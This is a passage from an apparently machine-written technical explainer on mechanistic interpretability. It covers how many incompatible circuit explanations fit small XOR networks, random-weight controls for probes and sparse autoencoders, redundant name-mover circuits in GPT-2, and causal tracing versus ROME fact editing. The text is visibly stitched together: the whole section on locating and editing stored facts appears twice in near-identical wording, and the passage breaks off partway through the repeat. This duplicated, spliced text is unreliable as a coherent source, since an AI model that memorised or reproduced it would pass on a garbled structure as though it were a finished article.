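| 0 | Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Force A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
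| 1 | Force B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each one-component circuit gives the wrong output for two of the four interventions, while the circuit with both A and B gives the right output for all four. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 is activation patching in the restoring direction, since 1 is the value A takes in the other run. Testing more interventions like these can rule out explanations but can't add new ones. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only on some prompts, and finding the interventions that would reveal it is an open problem.

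### Every explanation of XOR

That network was designed to be redundant. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether ordinary training produces the same ambiguity. They trained a small multilayer perceptron to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

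The team defines an explanation as an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates, and a location, the neurons that carry out each gate. Researchers can look for either part first, so the team tried both orders.

In the circuit-first search, they tested every sub-network by deleting everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR without error. They then searched each surviving circuit layer by layer for logic gates that matched each neuron's activity. Because a neuron's activation is a continuous number, this involves choosing a threshold between the values that count as 0 and those that count as 1.

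In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both", and looked for neurons that held its intermediate values. They tested candidate neurons with interchange interventions, in which they patched the neurons, made the same swap in the formula, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree, and a mapping between formula and neurons is perfect if its accuracy is 100%. They counted only minimal perfect mappings, leaving out any that merely narrowed the activation ranges of another.

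They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect minimal mappings, although they tried only two formulas. In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 formulas that their rules allowed, and four had perfect mappings.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. For one circuit in that other network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations. One neuron in the first hidden layer counts as NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) with a cutoff of −0.003, and as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) with a cutoff of 0.321. In half of the interpretations, this neuron is NAND and its neighbor is NOR. A neuron in the next layer can then be read as an OR of the two or as a copy of the NAND. Those readings differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination. Similarly,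 two of the four formulas that fit this network use the same neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's values counts as 1.

Other differences are substantive. One of the formulas needs a neuron that signals "at least one input is 1", and the first and third neurons of the first hidden layer both fit perfectly, so someone who wanted to edit that step would have to choose between them.

### Larger networks and more tasks

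Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks, varying the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among the networks in which they found any explanation, the median number rose steeply with width:

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first (interpretations) | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first (perfect minimal mappings) | 8 | 3,700 |

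Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the team examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training one network to compute several gates in parallel had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, after which the changes were no longer significant. The team had expected a decline because a network that computes more gates has fewer neurons available for each.

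Other changes to training helped less. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

The neuron that could be an OR or a copy illustrates underspecification. The evidence doesn't cover the one situation in which the two explanations differ, so it fits both. The network with two pathways is overdetermined. Both pathways exist, but an explanation that leaves one out can still reproduce every normal output.

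*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with methods that predict something from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Restricting the allowed explanations, for example to simple probes, helps with this problem. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation, patching and circuit discovery, which need a richer set of interventions.

An intervention could also settle whether the XOR neuron is an OR or a copy, by forcing NAND to 0 and NOR to 1 and checking the neuron's output. But the network never enters that state by itself, so the result wouldn't show how it computes XOR on real inputs.

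Overdetermination also means that, although patching A has a definite effect, measuring that effect correctly doesn't settle whether A is *the* place that produces the behavior.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An easy way to check a method is to run it on a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism. If the method still returns a convincing explanation, its output on a trained network is weak evidence.

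*Dead Salmons* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on a number of randomized copies and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 randomized copies, p can fall as low as 0.048. One experiment used 100 randomized copies of BERT, an older language model from Google. At every layer, linear probes on the trained model's activations predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing did. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the randomized copies. Random layers don't erase words like "awful", which give away the sentiment.

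The control doesn't always eliminate the finding. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model, one of a family of open language models for research. Before any layer had processed them, the embeddings explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Comparing with random layers isolates what the trained layers add, whereas comparing with guesswork also counts information that was already in the words.

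Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. They had another language model describe what each latent responds to, then measured how well the description identified the tokens that activated it. In the larger models, the trained and random versions often had similar scores, even though their latents differed. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A high score therefore shows that a latent has a recognizable theme, but the theme may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned to compute.

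Researchers turned to interventions partly to avoid such false positives, but interventions can produce them too. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance. Whether those explanations count as false positives is debatable, because the networks did compute the gate. That objection is harder to apply to the results of Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

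Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. In a language model, an algorithm's variables rarely sit in separate neurons, so researchers use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two runs and convert the result back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

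This is because an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. The layer still holds the whole input, so the map can calculate any variable the algorithm needs, then set the activations so that the later layers give the required answer.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Using a neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. But the map failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. Accuracy with linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, followed the model's real ability more closely and came near 100% only once the model was fully trained. The team concedes, though, that it has no principled argument for preferring linear maps.

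Linear maps can also be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for the carried one in two-digit addition. They found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that let them swap the carry from one problem into another. A successful swap puts the carry from "18 + 11", which is 0, into "27 + 64", and the answer drops from 91 to 81. Yet deleting that subspace lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left it at 99.12% on average.

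Their explanation is that the map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without and one that shifts the answer by ten. A swap along the combined direction changes the answer as the algorithm requires, even if the model never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues note that a backup mechanism could also have hidden some of the damage from the deletion. Still, this is good evidence that a place can control a behavior even if the model doesn't compute it there.

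### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is a tool. On this view, if an explanation lets a researcher predict and control the network, it doesn't matter that other explanations exist. Physics has a similar case in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

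Some variety among explanations is also unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level changes the interpretation. Two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be true. This doesn't account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues kept the goal and the form of explanation fixed. The explanations they counted as incompatible disagreed about which algorithm the network runs or where in the network it runs.

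Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction while accepting that it depends on which maps a researcher allows. They connect this to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that naive accounts of what it takes to implement a computation make claims of implementation trivial. They suggest studying the question through generalization and prediction. By that standard, the map that failed on new names was a poor explanation despite its perfect score on familiar ones. The subspace for the carried 1 is a harder case because the swaps also worked on additions held out from training.

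Deleting A from the two-pathway network would not remove the harmful behavior, because B would still produce the harmful answers. A developer who relied on the explanation "A alone" could miss this, since it predicts every normal output and forcing A to 1 reliably produces the harmful answer.

A pragmatist can answer that the developer should have required the explanation to predict the effect of deleting A. That seems right, but it concedes much to the other side, because each additional intervention an explanation must predict can eliminate rivals. If the remaining explanations agree about every change a developer might make, choosing among them has no practical consequences. The interchangeable circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found may be close to this situation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, considers explanations that a company might file with a regulator,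 and reports that the circuits found under different defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable.

### What carries over to large models

The XOR counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model's behavior has. The networks had no attention heads and at most five neurons in a hidden layer. Wider networks had more explanations, and networks trained on more tasks had fewer. A language model is far larger and trained on far more tasks, and the small experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

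Méloux and colleagues also used somewhat more realistic data, training a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all of its circuits, so they searched only the last few layers, which were just three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. Otherwise, it has none.

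Experiments like these show that the usual criteria can accept many incompatible explanations of a trained network. They don't show how often this happens in larger models, though Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why it would. Researchers can still count every explanation within a small group of neurons in a language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

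## Choosing a name in GPT-2: many circuits for one behavior

Méloux and colleagues listed every explanation of the behavior of networks that compute XOR, but nobody can do this for a language model. Researchers can instead look for several explanations of one behavior and compare them. They have done this most often with a harmless behavior called indirect object identification. Given "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", a model should continue with "Bob", the indirect object of "gave".

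The task suits backward tracing better than refusal does. The answer is a single token and only two names compete for it, so the margin between them, the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice", is a natural output score. Templates with blanks for names, places and objects supply plenty of prompts, each with a right answer. Refusals, by contrast, can be worded in countless ways, and people disagree about when a model should refuse. GPT-2 small is also a convenient model to trace because it almost always gets the name right and has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Tracing difficulties that appear even under these conditions are unlikely to go away for refusals.

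### Backup heads

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task that became the field's standard example. Three groups of heads in its last layers act on the choice of name:

- Three primary name movers write "Bob" toward the output.
- Eight backup name movers can do the same job, but stay mostly inactive while the primary heads work.
- Two negative name movers lower the logits of names that earlier heads have begun to copy.

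Erramilli removed whole groups, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts from the same template, and measured how far the margin fell:

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Primary | 0.463 |
| Backup | 0.350 |
| Both, if the effects simply added up | 0.813 |
| Both, as measured | 1.869 |

Removing the backups causes a drop of 0.350 when the primary heads are in place, but a drop of 1.869 − 0.463 = 1.406, four times as much, when the primary heads are gone. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and Tom McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023.

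A researcher who removed heads one at a time would have concluded that the backups hardly matter, because 0.350 spread evenly over eight heads is about 0.04 each, near the bottom of a ranking. That mistake can change the predicted answer. In Erramilli's example prompt, Bob leads by 1.5. Adding up the separate effects predicts that Bob still leads by 0.687 after both groups are removed, but the measured effect of removing both puts Alice ahead by 0.369.

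The primary heads also look weaker than they are, and the backups are only part of the reason. Averaged over eight versions of the prompt, removing the primary heads lowered the margin by 0.304. Removing the negative heads raised it by 2.270, and removing both groups raised it by only 0.136. So once the negative heads are gone, removing the primary heads lowers the margin by 2.134, seven times as much as when the negative heads are present. The negative heads suppress names that other heads are copying. When the primary heads stop writing "Bob", the negative heads suppress it less, which cancels most of the loss.

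This second interaction also improves prediction more. Erramilli removed many other combinations of heads and tried to predict the results. Separate effects for the three groups explained 75.2% of the variance in held-out combinations. Adding a term for primary and backup heads together raised this to 77.4%, while a term for primary and negative heads together raised it to 88.7%. The backup effect is clearest when both groups are removed completely, but this test averages over many partial removals.

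### Two circuits that barely overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that GPT-2 contains many circuits for the task and that none of them is privileged. Backup heads, by contrast, suggest one main circuit with a spare.

They search for a circuit by gradient descent. Each of the model's 32,491 connections gets an adjustable number l, and the sigmoid σ(l) acts as the probability of keeping that connection. The search penalizes three things: wrong answers from the circuit, the number of connections it keeps, and right answers from the rest of the model without the circuit. To find an alternative, they search again with a fourth penalty:

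(1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over every connection e in the earlier circuit

Here |E| is the total number of connections. Reusing an old connection now adds a penalty, so the search uses different ones wherever they work equally well.

This produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every prompt. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in at least one of them, or 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5%, so repeating a search can make the answer seem more certain than it is.

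The circuits' components overlap by 64.2%, but each circuit touches roughly 70% of the components, so random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the circuits use the same parts with different wiring.

A circuit can also get a perfect score without matching the full model's margins, because it gets a prompt right whenever Bob's logit exceeds Alice's by any amount. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, several times with each of two goals. When the circuit only had to favor the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. They attribute the higher overlap to connections that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. The stricter goal could also exclude circuits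 that reach the right name in a way the model does not.

They support their view with a counting argument. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of the connections. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, and there are more choices than distinguishable totals, some choices must give nearly the same total. Those choices then give the same answer unless the names were almost tied.

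The argument assumes, without proving it, that the matching circuits also stay close to the full model. It also weakens as prompts are added, because each one multiplies the number of distinguishable totals. With 2,000 distinguishable margins per prompt, 600 prompts already allow more combinations than there are circuits of that size. The proof therefore makes multiple circuits plausible but doesn't show that GPT-2 must have them on a large set of prompts.

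### A circuit of three connections

Twenty searches with the overlap penalty had only eleven connections in common. Chen and colleagues found that three of these are enough to choose the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output.

That head is one of the two negative name movers, which suppress names, but the wiring suggests how it can still pick the right one. The circuit supplies the content that the head copies but gives its queries and keys no input, so the head should attend equally to every earlier position. "Alice" occurs twice in the prompt and "Bob" once, so the head would lower Alice's logit about twice as much and leave Bob ahead. The small circuit would then be choosing Bob by counting names, whereas in the intact model the same head lowers Bob's logit. If this is right, a circuit can pass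 the accuracy test by a method the model does not normally use.

The three connections overdetermine the model's choice of name. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

When Chen and colleagues also barred the search from using any of the three connections, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded once they separated the prompts by the order of the names, and they conclude that the three connections seem essential only when researchers treat the two orders as one task. But the right answer is always the first name in one set and always the second in the other. A circuit could succeed on either set without working out which name is repeated, so this is weak evidence that a circuit can do the original task without any of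 the three.

They argue that their finding differs from backup because backup heads become active only after damage, while their alternative circuits are active in normal operation. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they test each circuit with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero, a far larger disturbance than removing three heads. This test shows what a circuit can do alone, but not how much the intact model relies on it.

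If Chen and colleagues are right, common ways of grading tracing methods need to change. Some benchmarks plant a known circuit in a network and score a method by how closely it recovers that circuit, so an equally good alternative counts as an error. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, rewards circuits that preserve performance with as few components as possible. Chen and colleagues argue that this also assumes a single essential core. The assumption is milder in MIB, since two equally small and accurate circuits could score the same, but it becomes a problem when a researcher presents the top-scoring circuit as the only mechanism.

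### When the analyst's choices change

If many circuits fit, the one a researcher reports may depend on how the search was set up. *Explanation Multiplicity*, from August 2026, measured this for the same task and model, with the analysis plan registered before the main runs. The study varied seven choices:

- the search objective
- the method of ablation
- the contrasting prompts
- the evaluation metric
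- the threshold that sets circuit size
- the prompt variant
- the random seed that selects the prompts

Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of these circuits into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement named the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and classed the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

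Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement (41.1%) described a distributed circuit in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in late layers. Someone who wanted to edit the behavior would target early layers based on the first statement and late layers based on the second.

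These two statements describe circuits that differ in size as well as location, so they may conflict less than they appear to. A large circuit can include the early processing of the words, while a small one keeps only the last steps. The study measured disagreement about location more fairly by dropping size from the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size. In that comparison, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The figure for random circuits of equal size was 38.2%, so the searches found some real structure.

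Disagreement varied widely with circuit size. Circuits with ten connections disagreed about 45% of the time, and circuits with 10,000 never did. A third of all the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore among circuits that barely perform the task. Standardizing the analysis would have a limited effect. Even when the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, was held constant, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed before any control for size.

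### Many descriptions or many mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in June 2026, using a different task. A model reads a list of unrelated words, sees the first five again later, and must produce the word that followed them the first time. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a control condition with a natural mix. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

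The circuits looked specialized. In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared only 37% of their connections on average. The team then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits do:

1. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. The additions helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own.
2. They repeated the search on fresh samples from the same band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples.
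3. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with words of one band into a run with words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as it did within a band.

In those four models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. They included the known copying mechanism, in which some heads record which token came before and induction heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The team concludes that the search chose among interchangeable connections and so produced many descriptions of one mechanism.

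That conclusion depends on whether the tests would have detected a real difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, answer from a memorized table. In six models, removing attention heads broke only the copying and removing MLP blocks broke only the memorized answers, so the two rules clearly used different parts. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the transfer test can tell different mechanisms apart, at least in small models built for the purpose.

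*Explanation Multiplicity* based its contrary finding, that circuits were not interchangeable, on how often they succeeded on the same prompts. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But kappa is a poor test of whether two circuits share a mechanism, because it mostly compares guesses when the circuits are near 50% accuracy and a few rare mistakes when they are accurate. In the copying study, circuits in the four larger models were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, so they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The team measured 78% to 93% agreement. Circuits that pass the transfer tests might therefore also have a kappa near zero.

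The two studies also varied different things. The copying study changed the inputs while using one search method and one threshold per model, and its circuits mostly retained the model's accuracy. The name study changed the search method and included many circuits that did not work well. Running the transfer tests on the name study's more accurate circuits would show how much of the disagreement concerns the mechanism.

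Even a successful transfer leaves one possibility open. If a model had two complete pathways for copying, a circuit from either would work on every kind of input. Removing circuits from the full model separates the cases:

| Situation | Run a circuit on other inputs | Remove one circuit from the model |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, several descriptions | Works | Behavior fails |
| Parallel pathways, each sufficient | Works | Behavior survives |
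| Different mechanisms for different inputs | Fails | Behavior fails only on that circuit's inputs |

Bayat Makou and colleagues consider independent pathways possible but undemonstrated. Their removal results are evidence against fully separate pathways, since taking out any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than half a percent. In the name task, removing either of the two low-overlap circuits left accuracy at about 46%, close to chance, although most of the other circuit's connections were still in place. Chen and colleagues had designed their search to make the rest of the model fail, so it would have favored circuits containing any shared bottleneck, but removing one of two fully separate pathways would still not lower accuracy this much.

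The behavior more likely depends on a few connections that are essential as a group, surrounded by many replaceable ones. A single search can't distinguish the two kinds, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three and keeping the connections that most of them select. For a developer trying to change the behavior, those connections are a better starting point than any single circuit, though the three-connection chain shows that they may have to be changed together.

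## Stored facts: the place located and the place to edit

A developer who has traced an unwanted answer to part of a model will naturally try to repair that part. Researchers have tested whether this works mostly on facts, because facts have short right answers and edits to them are easy to check.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the usual way to locate a fact, causal tracing. It is activation patching in the restoring direction, with noise in place of a contrasting prompt. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the method runs the model on this sentence three times:

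1. In the clean run, the model works normally and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation to its clean value.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts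 about a subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the sentence. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model.

### Editing the traced layer

To test this, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats W, the second weight matrix of an MLP block, as a lookup table. The key k is the block's hidden activation at the subject's last token, and the value v is an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". ROME changes the matrix to

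W′ = W + abᵀ, with b = C⁻¹k and a = (v − Wk)/(bᵀk)

so that W′k = v. The matrix C records how keys vary in ordinary text, which lets ROME choose the change that disturbs other keys least.

After edits that inserted false facts written for the test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was a paraphrase. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. Edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effect peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

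That inference is weaker if, as they themselves suggested, a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP blocks. A successful edit would then show that the block can hold the new fact, but the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

### Edits that succeed elsewhere

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For many facts, the largest effect was outside layers 4 to 9, the range that researchers usually edited. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

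If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

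Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the effect of layer choice mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held for other measures of success and for other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained less. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even in the last of these tasks, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has no practical use, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

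Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries information about the fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. Since each layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The correlation may also be low because the trace itself is unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but if rewording often moves the peak by several layers, a trace of one prompt is weak evidence of which single layer to edit.

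In later comparisons, how well tracing identifies the layers to edit varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between a layer's tracing effect and how well edits worked there was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a wider range of layers than the trace picked out. Three localization methods agreed with one another in Dream, so a bad trace does not explain the mismatch. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by causal tracing with editing the last three layers in Gemma 3. Tracing improved the three main scores by less than half a point each. It gained four points on a finer test of whether edits generalize and lost more than two on a finer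 test of whether they leave unrelated behavior unchanged. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses the layer to edit using gradients for the old and new answers instead of tracing.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Hase and colleagues left open how an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They first show it in a small network where the input x feeds three hidden units and the output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Units h₁ and h₃ copy x, and h₂ is always 0, so the output equals x and the signal passes through h₃.

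- h₁ is disconnected. It varies with the input but can't affect the output.
- h₂ is dormant. It could affect the output but never varies.

Patching either unit alone does nothing. But a researcher can also patch along a direction, which replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. Suppose the direction is halfway between h₁ and h₂, and the researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

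| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in h₁. The patch spreads that difference over both units, adding 2 to each, and h₂ then raises the output by 4. This is the same output that patching h₃ would have produced, although h₃ still holds 1 and h₂ has a value it never takes in normal operation.

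MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, a block's 3,072 hidden activations feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 block during the name task. It sits between heads that signal which name to avoid and heads that read the signal, but earlier work had found it contributes little. They used gradient descent to find the direction whose patching most changed the choice of name. Patching along it cut the margin between the names by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole block slightly increased the margin. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream cut the margin by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

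Fact editing is algebraically similar to changing an activation along a single direction. For an activation x, a ROME edit adds (bᵀx)a to the block's output, which is a multiple of the vector a that depends only on x's component along b. Changing an activation along a direction v similarly adds a multiple of Wv that depends on the component along v. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention of this second kind closely approximates the ROME edit, and that it stops working almost completely when its disconnected part is removed. They also proved the converse, that each successful patch of this kind has a matching ROME-style edit. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never held the fact, because it builds a new route to the answer. That is legitimate for an edit, whose purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact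 was stored there.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first object that the test would also reject the correct answer. They apply it to h₃ in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of the h₃ direction is also disconnected, because lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

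They also argue that the effects are ordinary facts about representations spread over many units. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this, since rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take the role of h₃. They reply that heads and MLP blocks in a real model do different jobs, so an explanation shouldn't freely mix their activations. The verdict therefore depends on which basis is used, as it did for Erramilli's compiled programs.

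I think the objection only rules out relying on the test alone, because the null result from patching the whole block and the success with random weights don't depend on the test.

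## Stored facts: the place located and the place to edit

A developer who has traced an unwanted answer to part of a model will naturally try to repair that part. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on facts, because a fact has a short correct answer and an edit to it is easy to check.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the usual way to locate a fact, causal tracing. It is activation patching in the restoring direction, with noise in place of a contrasting prompt. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the method runs the model on this sentence three times:

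1. In the clean run, the model works normally and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation to its clean value.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject,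 and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the sentence. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model.

### Editing the traced layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats W, the second weight matrix of an MLP block, as a lookup table. The key k is the block's hidden activation at the subject's last token, and the value v is an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". ROME changes the matrix to

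W′ = W + abᵀ, with b = C⁻¹k and a = (v − Wk)/(bᵀk)

so that W′k = v. The matrix C records how keys vary in ordinary text, which lets ROME choose the change that disturbs other keys least.

The edits worked well. On a set of false facts written for the test, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in essentially every case, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, it did so only 40.4% of the time. Edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effect peaked. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

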